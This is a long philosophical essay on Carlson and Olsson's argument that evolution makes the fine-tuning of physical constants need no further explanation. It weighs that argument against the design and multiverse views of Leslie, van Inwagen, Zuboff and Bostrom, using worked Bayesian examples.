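# Carlson and Olsson's argument that our existence needs no further explanation

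## The reasoning from fine-tuning to a designer or many universes

In *Is Our Existence in Need of Further Explanation?* (1998), the philosophers Erik Carlson and Erik J. Olsson argue that evolution explains the presence of rational beings well enough, and that the features of the universe that make intelligent life possible need no further explanation. The article, published in the journal *Inquiry* (volume 41, number 3, pages 255–275), is a reply to philosophers who take those features as evidence that either a rational being created our universe on purpose or ours is one of a vast number of universes that actually exist.

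Carlson and Olsson argue against John Leslie, Peter van Inwagen and Arnold Zuboff. Leslie and van Inwagen compare the existence of a universe with rational beings to drawing the one winning straw among millions. Zuboff compares it to how great a coincidence a person's own conception would be if it had required one particular sperm cell. Carlson and Olsson reject both comparisons, mainly because they think a surprising fact need not have surprising causes. They call a single universe with its own constants and initial conditions a "cosmos" (plural "cosmoi").

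### Fine-tuning and the hypotheses about it

Physical theories contain numbers that the theories do not determine, such as the strengths of the forces or those describing the universe just after the big bang. Fine-tuning is the fact that life would be impossible if some of these numbers were slightly different. A universe can be fine-tuned in this sense without a tuner, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* points out, although the word suggests one.

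The speed at which the early cosmos expanded is a standard example of fine-tuning. In the classical big bang model, a slightly higher speed would have spread matter out before galaxies could form, leaving only thinning hydrogen gas. At a slightly lower speed, the cosmos would have collapsed soon after the big bang. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, quotes Stephen Hawking's estimate that the cosmos would have recollapsed before reaching its present state if the expansion rate one second after the big bang had been smaller by one part in 10^17.

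Not everyone accepts that the margins are so narrow. The astrophysicist Fred Adams, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, thinks the range of habitable settings is quite considerable. Fumagalli also counts Carlson and Olsson among those who doubt that anyone knows what forms intelligent life could take. Physics may yet remove some of the fine-tuning. Cosmologists developed the theory of inflation, a burst of very rapid early expansion, largely to avoid having to assume finely adjusted starting conditions. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Nick Bostrom replies that inflation seems to need some fine-tuning of its own, and that the newer versions that may avoid this do so by bringing in many universes. He adds that we can ask what fine-tuning would give us reason to believe, if it were real, without first establishing that it is. Carlson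 and Olsson's main argument answers that conditional question, so a change in the physics would not refute it.

Suppose, then, that the cosmos is fine-tuned. Three hypotheses compete to account for it.

The chance hypothesis is that there is one cosmos, whose constants fell in the life-permitting range by chance. Carlson and Olsson think we may be content with this hypothesis.

According to the design hypothesis, some being or principle outside the cosmos made life-permitting constants likely. God is the obvious candidate, but Leslie also takes seriously a Neoplatonic view on which an ethical principle can bring a world into existence without a personal creator.

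The multiverse hypothesis is that very many cosmoi with different constants actually exist. They must be actual, because merely possible cosmoi would explain nothing. If enough different cosmoi exist, it is no longer improbable that at least one permits life.

Design and a multiverse could both be real, as Bostrom notes, but evidence for one weakens the case for the other, since either alone would explain the fine-tuning. Philosophers who start from the same premise have reached different conclusions. In *Introducing an idea*, the opening chapter of *Calling for Explanation*, Baras describes Leslie as agnostic about God and willing to defend either alternative. According to Baras, van Inwagen develops the reasoning into an argument for God's existence, while Derek Parfit rules God out because of the evil in the world and settles on many universes. Fumagalli lists one more option, a future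 physical theory from which the constants would follow.

The multiverse hypothesis needs an observation selection effect to explain why we find ourselves in one of the rare life-permitting cosmoi rather than one of the many barren ones. An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Even if most cosmoi are lifeless, every observer sees one that permits life. Leslie states the underlying principle in *Observership in Cosmology*: if the universe around us were hostile to life, we could not be observing it. This principle is close to a truism on its own and is compatible with there being only one cosmos, but its use in the argument depends on the other cosmoi existing.

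### What "in need of explanation" means

Puzzlement is an unreliable guide to whether a fact needs explaining, so Carlson and Olsson define "in need of explanation" by a standard of reasonable belief. In a passage Fumagalli quotes from page 257 of their paper, a fact is in need of explanation when it would be "epistemically unsatisfactory" to leave it unexplained or attribute it to chance. A fact can meet this definition even if it has no explanation. Someone who calls fine-tuning a brute fact may therefore be right and still be too easily satisfied, given the evidence.

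Scientists prefer simple theories, so it is fairly uncontroversial that a theory is unsatisfactory if twenty or so numbers have to be put in by hand. Bostrom grants this but sets it aside because it has little to do with life. A theory with a single adjustable constant could be very simple and still be fine-tuned, if life depended delicately on that constant, and a theory could have dozens of arbitrary constants that made no difference to life. The disputed question is whether fine-tuning for life calls for explanation for reasons beyond the general preference for simpler theories.

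### Improbable facts and surprising facts

An event's improbability alone is not enough to call for an explanation. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and gets a jumble of heads and tails, that exact sequence had a probability of 1 in 2^100, but nobody would think twice about it. A run of 100 heads has the same probability, yet anyone who saw it would suspect the coin. Similarly, when one person wins a lottery with a billion tickets, nobody finds it suspicious, because somebody had to win. If one person wins three separate lotteries of a thousand tickets each, holding one ticket in each, the probability is also one in a billion, but people start to suspect that the draws were rigged.

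The biologist Stephen Jay Gould put a life-permitting cosmos in the same class as the jumbled coin tosses, because something has to happen and any particular outcome looks amazing if you dwell on the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Carlson and Olsson with Gould on this point. Leslie accepts that improbable events do not in general need explaining, but thinks a life-permitting cosmos does, because we can already glimpse a tidy way it might be explained. Van Inwagen holds a similar principle. On their view, whether a fact needs explaining depends partly on which candidate explanations are available.

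The philosopher Paul Horwich offered a more exact account. Let E be the fact in question, C the circumstances that made E seem improbable (here, the chance hypothesis), and K some rival hypothesis. In Bostrom's summary, E is surprising when four conditions hold:

1. E is very improbable: P(E) ≈ 0.
2. Learning E sharply lowers the probability of C: P(C|E) ≪ P(C).
3. K would make E nearly certain: P(E|K) ≈ 1.
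4. The prior probability of K, meaning its probability before E is counted, is small but not too small.

The run of heads meets these conditions, because a two-headed coin would make it certain, and two-headed coins are rare but real. The last condition is needed because anyone can invent a hypothesis to fit any result. For example, an invisible magician who wanted exactly this jumble of heads and tails would have made it certain, but the magician is so improbable beforehand that the result remains unremarkable.

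George Schlesinger objected with the example of a tornado that touches down in three places and each time destroys one house, where the three houses are the only buildings a certain person owned. This is astonishing, yet nobody has a rival hypothesis to offer or stops believing that the tornado moved at random. The event is therefore surprising even though it does not meet the conditions. Dan Baras, in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, answers objections of this type by separating the feeling of surprise from the property that matters to the argument. Someone who wins a million dollars in a lottery is very surprised but has no reason to think it was anything but luck. This answer seems right, and it also helps with the fine-tuning dispute, because physicists' amazement on discovering the narrow margins does not by itself settle whether the margins need explaining.

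Baras also finds two accounts mixed together in Horwich's text. On the first, a surprising fact E undermines the beliefs C that made it improbable. On the second, some rival hypothesis would make E highly probable. The first can apply without the second. In one of Baras's examples, E lowers the probability of C from 0.9 to 0.5 even though E has a probability of only 0.005 if C is false. Horwich told Baras in correspondence that the first was the official account and that a rival hypothesis was just one way for C to be undermined. Leslie and van Inwagen rely on a rival hypothesis.

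### The straw lottery

Van Inwagen's best-known contribution is a thought experiment against people who reason like Gould. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, all of different lengths. If you draw any but the shortest, you will die before you can find out that you drew the wrong one. You draw, and to your astonishment you are alive and holding the shortest straw. Van Inwagen thinks the only reasonable conclusion is that some unknown benefactor rigged the draw in your favour.

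Van Inwagen then imagines someone objecting that you had to draw some straw, and that you were as likely to draw the shortest as the 256,057th-shortest, since each had a probability of .000000954. Drawing the 256,057th-shortest would not have suggested a set-up or needed any explanation, the objector says, so drawing the shortest does not need one either. The objector adds that the only real difference is that with the other straw you would not have been alive to remark on how unlikely it was. Van Inwagen calls this reply silly, and calls the corresponding argument about the cosmos one of the most "annoyingly obtuse" in the history of philosophy.

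Death is instant in the example so that the case resembles ours. If the constants had been different, nobody would have been there to notice, and the loser likewise never learns of losing. The example is meant to show that a survivor still has every reason to suspect a set-up.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows where the mocked reply goes wrong. For two competing hypotheses K and C it reads

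P(K|E) / P(C|E) = (P(K) / P(C)) × (P(E|K) / P(E|C)).

The left side is the ratio of K's probability to C's, given the evidence. The first factor on the right is the same ratio before taking the evidence into account. The second is the ratio of their likelihoods, where a hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true.

Let K be rigging by a benefactor, C a fair draw, and E your drawing the shortest straw. Suppose that before the draw you give rigging a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a fair draw 999 in 1,000. The first factor, the ratio of these probabilities, is then 1/999. A competent benefactor makes it certain that you draw the shortest straw and survive, while a fair draw gives this a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so the second factor is 1,048,576. The product is about 1,050, so after the draw rigging is about 1,050 times as probable as a fair draw.

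The second factor depends on both the probability of drawing a given straw if the draw is fair and the probability of drawing it if the draw is rigged. The person who says that some straw had to be drawn is right that the first probability is the same for every straw, but the second is not. A benefactor who wants you alive would make sure you drew the shortest straw, so under rigging the probability of drawing it is one, and the probability of drawing the 256,057th-shortest is zero.

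The result also depends heavily on the prior. If the chance that anyone could have rigged the draw was one in a billion, a fair draw is still more than 950 times as probable as rigging after the same survival. The two are equally probable when the prior is roughly one in a million. Bostrom therefore agrees that the mocked reply is silly, provided that rigging was not too improbable initially and that there was only one lottery. He takes the open question to be whether our situation is like the survivor's.

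The second proviso matters because Leslie and van Inwagen, as Carlson and Olsson present them, allow a survivor to conclude either that someone rigged the draw or that many such lotteries took place. With enough lotteries, somebody was likely to win one. It is harder to say what likelihood to use for this alternative, since other people's draws don't affect which straw you draw.

Applying the rule to the cosmos raises a further difficulty, because the possible settings cannot be counted as the straws can. The philosopher Timothy McGrew and colleagues, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, point out that a constant could logically have had any value on an infinite line. If the probability is spread evenly over that line, every finite range has a probability of zero, however wide it is. A life-permitting range would then be improbable whether or not life depended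 delicately on the constants, so the argument would no longer depend on fine-tuning. Fumagalli replies that physics gives reasons to limit the range, since current theories are well defined only up to a certain scale, and that the probabilities express how strongly the evidence supports a belief, which does not require an exact figure. This is a fair defence of the claim that life-permitting constants are very improbable on the chance hypothesis, but it does not give the cosmic calculation a figure as definite as the 1,048,576 straws.

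## Why explaining life by evolution is said to be enough

The survivor of the straw lottery has no idea how the shortest straw ended up in their hand. Our position is better in one respect, because biologists know a good deal about how rational beings came to exist. Carlson and Olsson rest their main argument on this knowledge. Reconstructed in steps, the argument is:

1. The existence of rational beings is surprising, so it needs an explanation.
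2. Evolution explains it.
3. The evolutionary explanation relies on the constants having life-permitting values.
4. A fact that explains a surprising fact need not be surprising itself.
5. So the life-permitting constants need no further explanation.

Carlson and Olsson call the fourth step the nonheredity of "surprise value", meaning whatever makes an improbable fact surprising and not merely improbable. The idea is attractive because good explanations often lead from something remarkable to something ordinary. A doctor who traces a strange rash to a new washing powder has explained it, without needing an equally strange reason why the shop stocked that powder. If every cause of a surprising fact had to be surprising too, no explanation of such a fact could end in ordinary facts.

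However, the conclusion does not follow from the fourth step alone. Even if a cause *need not* be surprising, this particular cause might be. Carlson and Olsson also need the premise that life-permitting constants are not surprising in their own right, which is close to Gould's view that any setting of the constants would have been equally improbable.

### A lottery win and a run of heads

Suppose a woman who has just lost her job buys one lottery ticket and wins the jackpot. She is astonished. She won because the last ball hit the side of the drum at a certain angle and rolled into the chute. Nobody would find that bounce remarkable, so a startling fact has an unremarkable cause, as the fourth step allows.

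The example supports Carlson and Olsson less than it seems to, because the win never needed explanation in their sense. It was always reasonable to put it down to chance. Suppose instead that the winner is married to the engineer who maintains the drum. Now both the win and the bounce give some reason to doubt that the draw was fair, and an investigator would want to weigh the ball to check for tampering.

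A run of 100 heads is a harder case for the fourth step. Suppose someone films the tosses and correctly explains each result by the speed, spin and height of the launch. Each launch is quite ordinary on its own, but it would still be a mistake to stop suspecting the person who tossed the coin. Getting 100 launches in a row with the right speed and spin for heads is just as improbable as getting 100 heads in a row, and a practised cheat would account for both.

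Bhogal's *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation* discusses a historical case of this kind from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. The eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot found that male births had outnumbered female births in London in each of 82 years. One could in principle explain this birth by birth from the physical details, but Kitcher argues that the regularity would then look like a "gigantic coincidence". A better explanation is that evolution tends to produce equal numbers of males and females at sexual maturity, and since more boys than girls die in infancy, there is evolutionary pressure for more male births. This makes the whole pattern likely, which the separate physical histories do not.

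Some matches are coincidences even when they have a complete causal history. In Tamar Lando's example, which Bhogal also discusses, a boy throws a ball that bounces off two balconies in turn, hitting the high A of a grand piano on each one. Lando thinks explaining why each note was an A does not explain why the two notes were the same. Bhogal is not convinced, because the ball's path connects the two strikes. Whichever of them is right, nobody concludes that the boy planned for the notes to match.

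De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, distinguishes two senses of "explanation". In the first, an explanation is the content of a true "because" statement. In the second, it is the act of telling someone why, which succeeds only if it brings understanding, removes surprise or the like. The launch conditions explain the run of heads in the first sense, but reciting them does not remove the surprise. Evolution also explains rational beings in the first sense, but it remains to be seen whether it removes the reason for doubting chance.

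The coin and piano cases seem to differ in whether there is a plausible alternative to chance. A cheat could control the launches, but it is hard to believe that a boy could aim a ball so well. This suggests that a surprising fact makes its cause surprising too when some reasonably plausible alternative to chance would have made that cause likely.

### Testing the fourth step with probabilities

The following derivation, which is not taken from the literature, tests the fourth step. Let L be the fact that rational beings exist and F the fact that the constants permit life. Let C be the chance hypothesis and K the hypothesis that a designer sets the constants and then does nothing more.

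Rational beings can exist only if the constants permit life, so L entails F. The probability of L on either hypothesis is therefore the probability of F multiplied by the probability of L once F is given:

P(L|K) = P(F|K) × P(L|F and K)

P(L|C) = P(F|C) × P(L|F and C)

Since the designer does nothing after setting the constants, evolution has the same chance of producing rational beings on both hypotheses. The last factor is then the same in both lines and can be written P(L|F). It cancels when we divide the first line by the second:

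P(L|K) / P(L|C) = P(F|K) / P(F|C).

For illustration, let P(F|C) be 0.000001, P(F|K) be 0.5 and P(L|F) be 0.9. Then P(L|K) is 0.45 and P(L|C) is 0.0000009, a ratio of 500,000. The ratio for the constants, 0.5 divided by 0.000001, is also 500,000. Explaining rational beings by the constants therefore leaves the evidence for the designer as strong as it was. How well evolution explains rational beings makes no difference here, because the ratio would be the same if P(L|F) were 0.0001.

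Evolution does weaken the case for another kind of designer, one who intervenes to make living things. In 1802 William Paley argued for such a designer from the delicate adjustment of organisms, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, modern biologists attribute to evolution. On the numbers above, a designer who guaranteed rational beings once the constants were right would raise their probability from 0.9 to 1, a factor of about 1.1, so their existence is hardly evidence for that designer. Carlson and Olsson's argument works well against Paley's designer, but not against one whose only act is to set the constants, because evolution starts after that act.

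A ratio of 500,000 does not show that there is a designer. If a designer was initially a million times less probable than chance, chance is still twice as probable given the evidence. The figure of 0.5 can also be doubted, since it assumes that a designer would be fairly likely to want life. But a lower figure weakens the evidence from rational beings and the evidence from the constants equally, so it does not support the fourth step.

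### Whether surprise depends on significance

The best defence of nonheredity is probably that surprise depends on significance as well as probability. Rational beings matter in a way that radiation or gas does not. The constants are just numbers, such as the ratio of two masses, and are not valuable in themselves. On this view, the surprise disappears when we trace rational beings back to the constants, much as it did when we traced the jackpot back to the bouncing ball.

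This defence has some force against the derivation, which described the constants as "permitting life" and so brought the significance back in. Perhaps an evolutionary explanation should cite only the exact values, without mentioning what they lead to, but the result is the same. Suppose there are a billion equally likely settings, of which 1,000 permit life, and that a designer would, with probability 0.5, pick one of those 1,000 at random. Our exact setting then has a probability of one in a billion under chance and 0.0005 under design, so the ratio is again 500,000.

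Things with no significance of their own can gain it from their effects. Fumagalli quotes the physicist Luke Barnes on a burglar who supposedly guessed a 12-digit code by chance. The digits mean nothing by themselves, but they open the safe, which is a good reason to suspect that the burglar knew them. Likewise, anyone who wanted rational beings to exist would have a reason to care about the constants. I think the defence explains only why a list of constants does not *feel* surprising.

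### Two objections to the straw lottery

Carlson and Olsson also dispute the comparison between the cosmos and the straw lottery. They first point out that whether the survivor should conclude the lottery was rigged depends on how probable rigging was before the draw. With the one-in-a-billion prior considered earlier, a fair draw remains about 950 times as probable as rigging, so the survivor should attribute the result to luck.

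Bostrom grants this in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* but thinks it is no objection to van Inwagen, who never claimed that the example could settle the prior probabilities. A supporter of many universes can accept this and reply that the prior probability of a multiverse is not that small. How small it may be depends on how extreme the fine-tuning is and which other explanations are available.

Bostrom is right about the evidence, since even in the billion-to-one case, survival makes rigging about a million times more probable than it was. But chance remains 950 times as probable as rigging, so it is hard to see how the chance hypothesis is unsatisfactory in Carlson and Olsson's sense. By their definition, then, the prior probability matters more than Bostrom allows.

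Their second objection applies nonheredity to the straws. We know roughly how intelligent life developed from inorganic matter, whereas in van Inwagen's story you, the survivor, know nothing about what led to your winning draw. To make the cases more alike, Carlson and Olsson add a detailed causal explanation that begins 24 hours before the draw, in which a crucial link is that you drank exactly two pints of Guinness the night before. They say it "does not seem very reasonable" to conclude that, unless there were a great many lotteries, somebody made you drink two pints so that you would draw the shortest straw.

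Bostrom finds the example unfair. He agrees that you would be reluctant to suspect rigging, but thinks this is because hardly anyone could rig a lottery this way. The culprit would have had to predict the long and fragile chain of events that a choice of drink would set off. The prior probability of rigging is therefore negligible, whatever we know about the causes.

To separate the two factors, Bostrom imagines straws lying far apart over a vast area, each reached by its own unbranching railway track from the same central station. You travel along one track and pick up the shortest straw at the end. The track, and so the causal explanation, can be of any length, but its length doesn't affect how suspicious you should be. Your suspicion should depend on whether a benefactor could have put you on the right track at the start. People who believe in a cosmic designer usually credit it with superhuman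 knowledge, so he thinks it could well have foreseen which starting conditions were likely to lead to life.

The railway example seems to refute the claim that known causes by themselves weaken the suspicion. The Guinness example also has a simpler problem. Two pints are unremarkable partly because they are only a small part of the cause, like one launch among the 100 tosses. But it is improbable that your drinking and everything else that affected the draw would combine to give you the shortest straw. Foresight also matters to the earlier derivation, because a designer who didn't know which constants lead to life would be no more likely than chance to choose them, and the ratio of 500,000 would fall to one.

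### Pebbles and stopping points

Cory Juhl reached a conclusion similar to Carlson and Olsson's in 2006 by a different route. Juhl calls a phenomenon "causally ramified" if its existence depends on a large and varied collection of logically independent facts. Life is surely causally ramified, so one would expect it to be sensitive to the constants. Almost everything larger than microscopic is also causally ramified, even a pebble in a back yard, and nobody infers a designer from the pebble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Juhl concludes that fine-tuning does not require "exotic explanations involving super-Beings or super-universes".

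Carlson and Olsson deny that a surprising fact must have surprising causes. Juhl takes it as known that life exists and finds it unsurprising that life depends on so many things. As the encyclopedia points out, Leslie and van Inwagen mean something else when they call fine-tuning surprising. They set aside the knowledge that life exists and ask whether one should have expected the constants to permit it. Both sides can be right, since a complicated machine predictably stops working if one changes almost any part, but this does not make it likely that loose parts will fall together into a machine.

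Fumagalli has two replies to Juhl. The first is an example in which a monkey types all 5,020 letters of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno* without a mistake. Like the run of heads, this would be far more likely if someone had interfered. The second is that intelligent life is valuable in a way that pebbles are not, because intelligent beings can explore the cosmos, make moral decisions and think about the meaning of their existence.

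Critics suspect that the second reply reflects human vanity. John Earman joked about mud worms who marvel that they could not survive if mud conducted heat slightly differently. Fumagalli answers that the valuable abilities need not belong to humans, so the reply does not depend on favouring our own species. That answers the charge of bias, but the value of life supports a rival hypothesis only if that hypothesis makes valuable outcomes more likely. A benevolent designer would make them more likely, but it is less clear why value should count in favour of many universes, and Fumagalli leaves that question aside.

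Fumagalli finds another defence of the chance hypothesis in Carlson and Olsson. Every explanation has to stop somewhere, and the constants may be a better place to stop than a designer, a multiverse or some unknown law, each of which would itself be unexplained. Fumagalli replies that the match between the constants and the narrow range that life requires is too improbable to accept as a brute fact when there are plausible alternatives. He adds that even if some things need no explanation, it does not follow that the constants are among them.

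Physicists sometimes try to explain coincidences rather than accept them. Bhogal gives the example of dark energy and dark matter, which make up similar proportions of the energy in the universe today, although current theories imply that one or the other dominates at most other times. Some physicists have built models to explain the similarity. This supports Fumagalli's view that coincidences count against a theory, but it does not show that every proposed explanation is worth accepting. The drawback of leaving a designer unexplained should be counted in the prior probability of design. If the designer is improbable enough, it is reasonable to leave the constants unexplained, whether or not surprise passes from effects to causes.

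### Whether it is surprising that anything exists

One could also ask why there is any cosmos at all. Carlson and Olsson (2001), in *The Presumption of Nothingness*, examine the traditional argument that its existence should surprise us, because the simplest and least arbitrary possibility is that nothing exists. They defend this argument against van Inwagen, who argues that the probability of nothing existing is zero, because there are infinitely many ways for reality to be, all equally probable, and only one of them is empty. Carlson and Olsson deny that all the possibilities are equally probable. For example, among realities that contain only a fair coin and a machine that tosses it until it lands tails, one in which tails comes up on the first toss is clearly more probable than one in which it first comes up on the quadrillionth.

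Carlson and Olsson still do not conclude that we should be surprised. Scientists may value simple hypotheses because they are easier to work with, in which case simplicity would not make a hypothesis more likely to be true. Also, to weigh "nothing exists" fairly against its rivals, I would have to set aside every belief that some concrete thing exists, including the belief that I do, and it may be impossible to doubt my own existence even hypothetically. Carlson and Olsson leave both questions open. Doing so is consistent with their earlier paper, since any surprise would come from the simplicity of nothingness and would not have to pass from rational beings back to the constants.

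## Whether our existence is a coincidence for anyone

A lottery win astonishes the winner but not someone who reads about it in the newspaper, because the newspaper would have reported the win whoever had won. Arnold Zuboff thinks that, on the ordinary view of what a person is, your existence would similarly be an enormous coincidence for you but not for anyone else. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) therefore rejects that view for one that removes the coincidence, and he applies similar reasoning to the constants of physics. Carlson and Olsson reply that your existence isn't a coincidence for anyone, including you.

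### Two hundred million sperm cells

Zuboff explains coincidence with a roulette wheel of 37 numbers. If the only player at the table bets once and wins, that is a coincidence, because the number bet on and the number the ball stopped at were the same but were determined independently. If the player cheats by betting after the ball has stopped, there is no coincidence. There is also no coincidence if the ball stops at a number nobody bet on, since that is merely the number that came up.

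The same win can be a coincidence for one person and not for another. Suppose many people bet, and someone shows you a film of one of them winning. The win is a coincidence for you if the film was picked at random, but not if it was picked because it shows a win. For the winner it is a coincidence either way, because they would have seen their own bet whether it won or lost.

Zuboff applies this to conception. On a conservative estimate, 200,000,000 sperm cells compete to reach the egg. On the ordinary view of what a person is, only one of them could have led to you, and any other would have produced a brother or sister. Each of your parents' conceptions also required one particular sperm cell. The probability of all three conceptions happening as required is 1 in 200,000,000^3, or 1 in 8 × 10^24, and this ignores your earlier ancestors. Other people are like the viewers of the film chosen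 to show a winner, since they meet you only because you were conceived. But on the ordinary view you are like the player, tied to one particular bet.

Zuboff then treats your existence as evidence for "universalism", the view that all conscious beings are the same person. If universalism is true, you would have existed whichever sperm cell came first, so your existence is no coincidence. Zuboff concludes that you should accept universalism because it makes your existence much more probable than the ordinary view does. He considers the argument decisive, according to Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*.

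By Bayes' rule, the prior probability of universalism also matters. A ratio of 8 × 10^24 would overcome almost any prior, but not the prior of zero that someone who finds universalism incoherent would give it. The ratio is also doubtful, since it assumes that you may count your own conception as a bet that could have lost.

### From one person to many cosmoi

Zuboff arrived at the argument about conception by thinking about fine-tuning. In 1968 it occurred to him that life-permitting laws would require neither luck nor God if there were countless physical worlds with different laws. He compares our situation to waking from a drugged sleep. One visitor tells you that someone spun a roulette wheel with a billion numbers once, and that you would have slept forever unless a certain number came up. Another visitor says that there were countless wheels, and that the right number on any of them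 would have woken you. Your waking is far more probable on the second account, so you should prefer it. In the same way, intelligent life would be an incredible coincidence for us if ours were the only cosmos, but we should expect it if there are very many.

The logician Robert Stalnaker heard the argument in 1974 and objected that if you survive a long game of Russian roulette, you cannot conclude that many other people have played, because their games did nothing to help you survive. Zuboff came to agree. He changed the example so that each of countless sleepers has their own wheel and wakes only if it stops at the right number. Adding more wheels then raises the chance that somebody wakes without raising the chance that you do.

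Zuboff's solution was to add universalism, on which all the sleepers are you, so you wake whenever any wheel succeeds. His argument therefore supports many cosmoi only when combined with universalism, and someone who holds the ordinary view of persons must answer Stalnaker another way.

### A lottery nobody could enter

Carlson and Olsson answer that, for conceptual reasons, you could not have known beforehand that your "existence lottery" would take place, nor could you have named any of its outcomes. They say the same of the cosmos in a passage that *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* quotes from page 268 of their paper. They argue that nobody could have specified a cosmos suitable for life independently of its being the actual one, so its existence "does not seem to be a coincidence for anybody".

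This reply uses Zuboff's own account of coincidence against him. A coincidence requires two independent specifications of the same thing, such as the bet and the ball, and here there seems to be only one. A lottery winner would still have existed after losing, but you would never have existed if another sperm cell had come first. Zuboff thinks that your dependence on one cell would be enough to single it out. However, each of the 200,000,000 cells had a possible person who depended on it in the same way, so dependence singles out your cell only once you exist to point to it.

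The survivor of van Inwagen's straw lottery did exist beforehand and could have thought about drawing the shortest straw. Bostrom is not sure how heavily Carlson and Olsson rely on this difference against van Inwagen, because they discuss it while answering Zuboff. The difference would count against van Inwagen only if it affected whether the survivor has reason to suspect rigging.

### What specifying an outcome in advance changes

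Naming an outcome in advance can make it feel more surprising. A roulette player who has just bet on 17 gasps when the ball stops there, while everyone else at the table sees an ordinary spin. But Carlson and Olsson define the need for explanation in terms of what it is reasonable to believe, so their argument cannot rest on a difference in feeling.

Naming an outcome in advance also prevents people from choosing a target after the event, like someone who shoots at a barn and then paints a bullseye around the hole. A critic might suspect that living things have chosen life as a target in this way. Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, turns the precaution into a rule that we should assess the outcome of a random process using only evidence that someone could have described before anyone observed the outcome, even if no one did. Epstein argues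 that fine-tuning does support many cosmoi under this rule, so someone who cares about specifying outcomes in advance need not accept Carlson and Olsson's conclusion.

Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, doubts that we need Epstein's rule. Low prior probabilities already give some protection against hypotheses made up to fit a result, such as the magician hypothesis for the jumbled coin tosses. The hypothesis of a creator who wanted rational beings may also have a low prior, but it is much older than the discovery of fine-tuning, so nobody made it up to fit the constants.

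Carlson and Olsson's argument works only if specifying an outcome in advance also changes how strongly that outcome supports one hypothesis over another. It generally does not. The run of 100 heads is strong evidence for a two-headed coin even if nobody predicted it.

### The person in the incubator

Someone who sees a run of heads existed beforehand and could have predicted it. Bostrom constructs a case in which nobody could have predicted anything. In an otherwise lifeless universe, a simple, mindless automaton is about to pick a straw at random from a big bunch. A person has been unconscious in an incubator since the beginning of time, and the machinery wakes this person only if the automaton picks the shortest straw. You wake up in the incubator, learn how the experiment works, and wonder whether it is surprising that the automaton picked the shortest straw.

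Carlson and Olsson's objection works against van Inwagen only if you would find nothing at all surprising about the modified lottery. Bostrom's intuition is that it is surprising, and van Inwagen would presumably agree. But Bostrom finds this less obvious than in the original lottery and admits that there seems to be room for opposing intuitions.

The intuition may be weaker partly because the universe in the story contains nobody who could have rigged the draw. We can add an alternative to chance without adding a person. Suppose 1,048,576 incubators have an automaton that picks a straw at random, and another 1,048,576 have one that searches for the shortest straw. Each bunch has as many straws as van Inwagen's lottery. All 1,048,576 people with a searching automaton wake up, along with an average of one person with a random automaton. If everyone who wakes concludes that their automaton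 searched, all but about one of them will be right. This reasoning is reliable even though nobody specified the outcome in advance.

The person in the incubator is unconscious before the draw but already exists. Goff describes a case without this feature. Jane learns that the doctor whose IVF treatment led to her existence rolled two dice and would fertilise the egg only on a double six. Goff argues, much as Stalnaker did, that Jane cannot conclude that many other doctors rolled dice too. But she might also wonder whether the dice were loaded to always land on double six. Loaded dice would have made her conception certain, whereas fair dice gave it a probability of 1 in 36. If she initially considered loaded and fair dice equally probable, she should now favour loaded dice by 36 to 1. The fact that she did not exist before the roll does not seem to weaken this inference.

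### The player and the guaranteed observer

In *The Perspectival Nature of Probability and Inference* (2000), Zuboff restates the view that Carlson and Olsson reject, without naming them. He imagines a hotel with a million rooms and an urn of a million beads in the lobby. Each of a million players draws a bead without looking, goes to a private room and only then opens their hand. A blue bead wins. In the "hard" game, only one bead is blue and the prize is large. In the "easy" game, all the beads are blue and the prizes are small.

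Suppose you are a player and you draw a blue bead. You had a one in a million chance of drawing blue in the hard game and were certain to in the easy game, so your draw favours the easy game by a million to one. In the hard game somebody must draw the blue bead, and that person will falsely believe that the game was easy. Zuboff thinks the belief is still justified, because any particular player was very unlikely to be the exception.

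Suppose you are an outside observer, and the organisers have promised to show you a winner whichever game takes place. You see someone holding a blue bead. Since you would have seen this in either game, it doesn't help you tell which one was played. You can agree that the winner should favour the easy game, but you cannot draw that conclusion yourself. If the organisers had picked the room at random instead, you could draw the same conclusion as the winner.

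Zuboff takes this to show that two people with the same information can rightly assign different probabilities. To rule out hidden clues, he puts a million such observers in a second hotel, each watching a winner on television. In the hard game they all watch the same winner, and in the easy game each watches a different one. The broadcast is one-way, because a winner who could hear from the viewers might count them and work out which game it was. One could also say that the two people have different evidence, since the player knows "the bead I drew is blue" and the viewer knows "the bead they chose to show me is blue", but the conclusions about the games would be the same.

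There is a good case that we resemble the guaranteed observer. A player could have found a losing bead in their hand, but nobody could find themselves in a barren cosmos. According to Fumagalli, Neil Manson and Elliott Sober raise an objection of this type, that observing life-permitting constants favours no hypothesis over chance because we were bound to observe them. Part of Fumagalli's answer is that physicists could have found a wide life-permitting range. Also, in the hard game, 999,999 of the million players see a losing bead and are not misled, whereas if the chance hypothesis is true, every observer who reasons like the player is misled.

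On the other side, we had no guarantee of seeing a winner. The guaranteed observer sees a blue bead in the hard game because that game always has a winner, whereas a single cosmos with constants set by chance would very probably have had no life and no observers. Imagine a smaller hotel in which one player draws one bead, and an observer asleep next door wakes only if it is blue. This observer can never see a losing bead, but would wake in only one in a million hard games and in every easy game, so waking favours the easy game by a million to one. The very few observers who wake in hard games are misled. Our position seems closest to this sleeper's, at least when we compare chance with a designer of a single cosmos.

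Conception is different, because some person would have resulted whichever sperm cell reached the egg. A million successful conceptions produce a million people who can marvel at their own existence, whether the ordinary view or universalism is true. Zuboff could count the people who were never conceived as the losing players, but the losers in his hotel are real people looking at real beads. Carlson and Olsson therefore seem right to reject his inference to universalism. Their reply is weaker when they extend it to the cosmos, because different physical constants would probably have produced no observers at all, whereas a different sperm cell would still have produced one.

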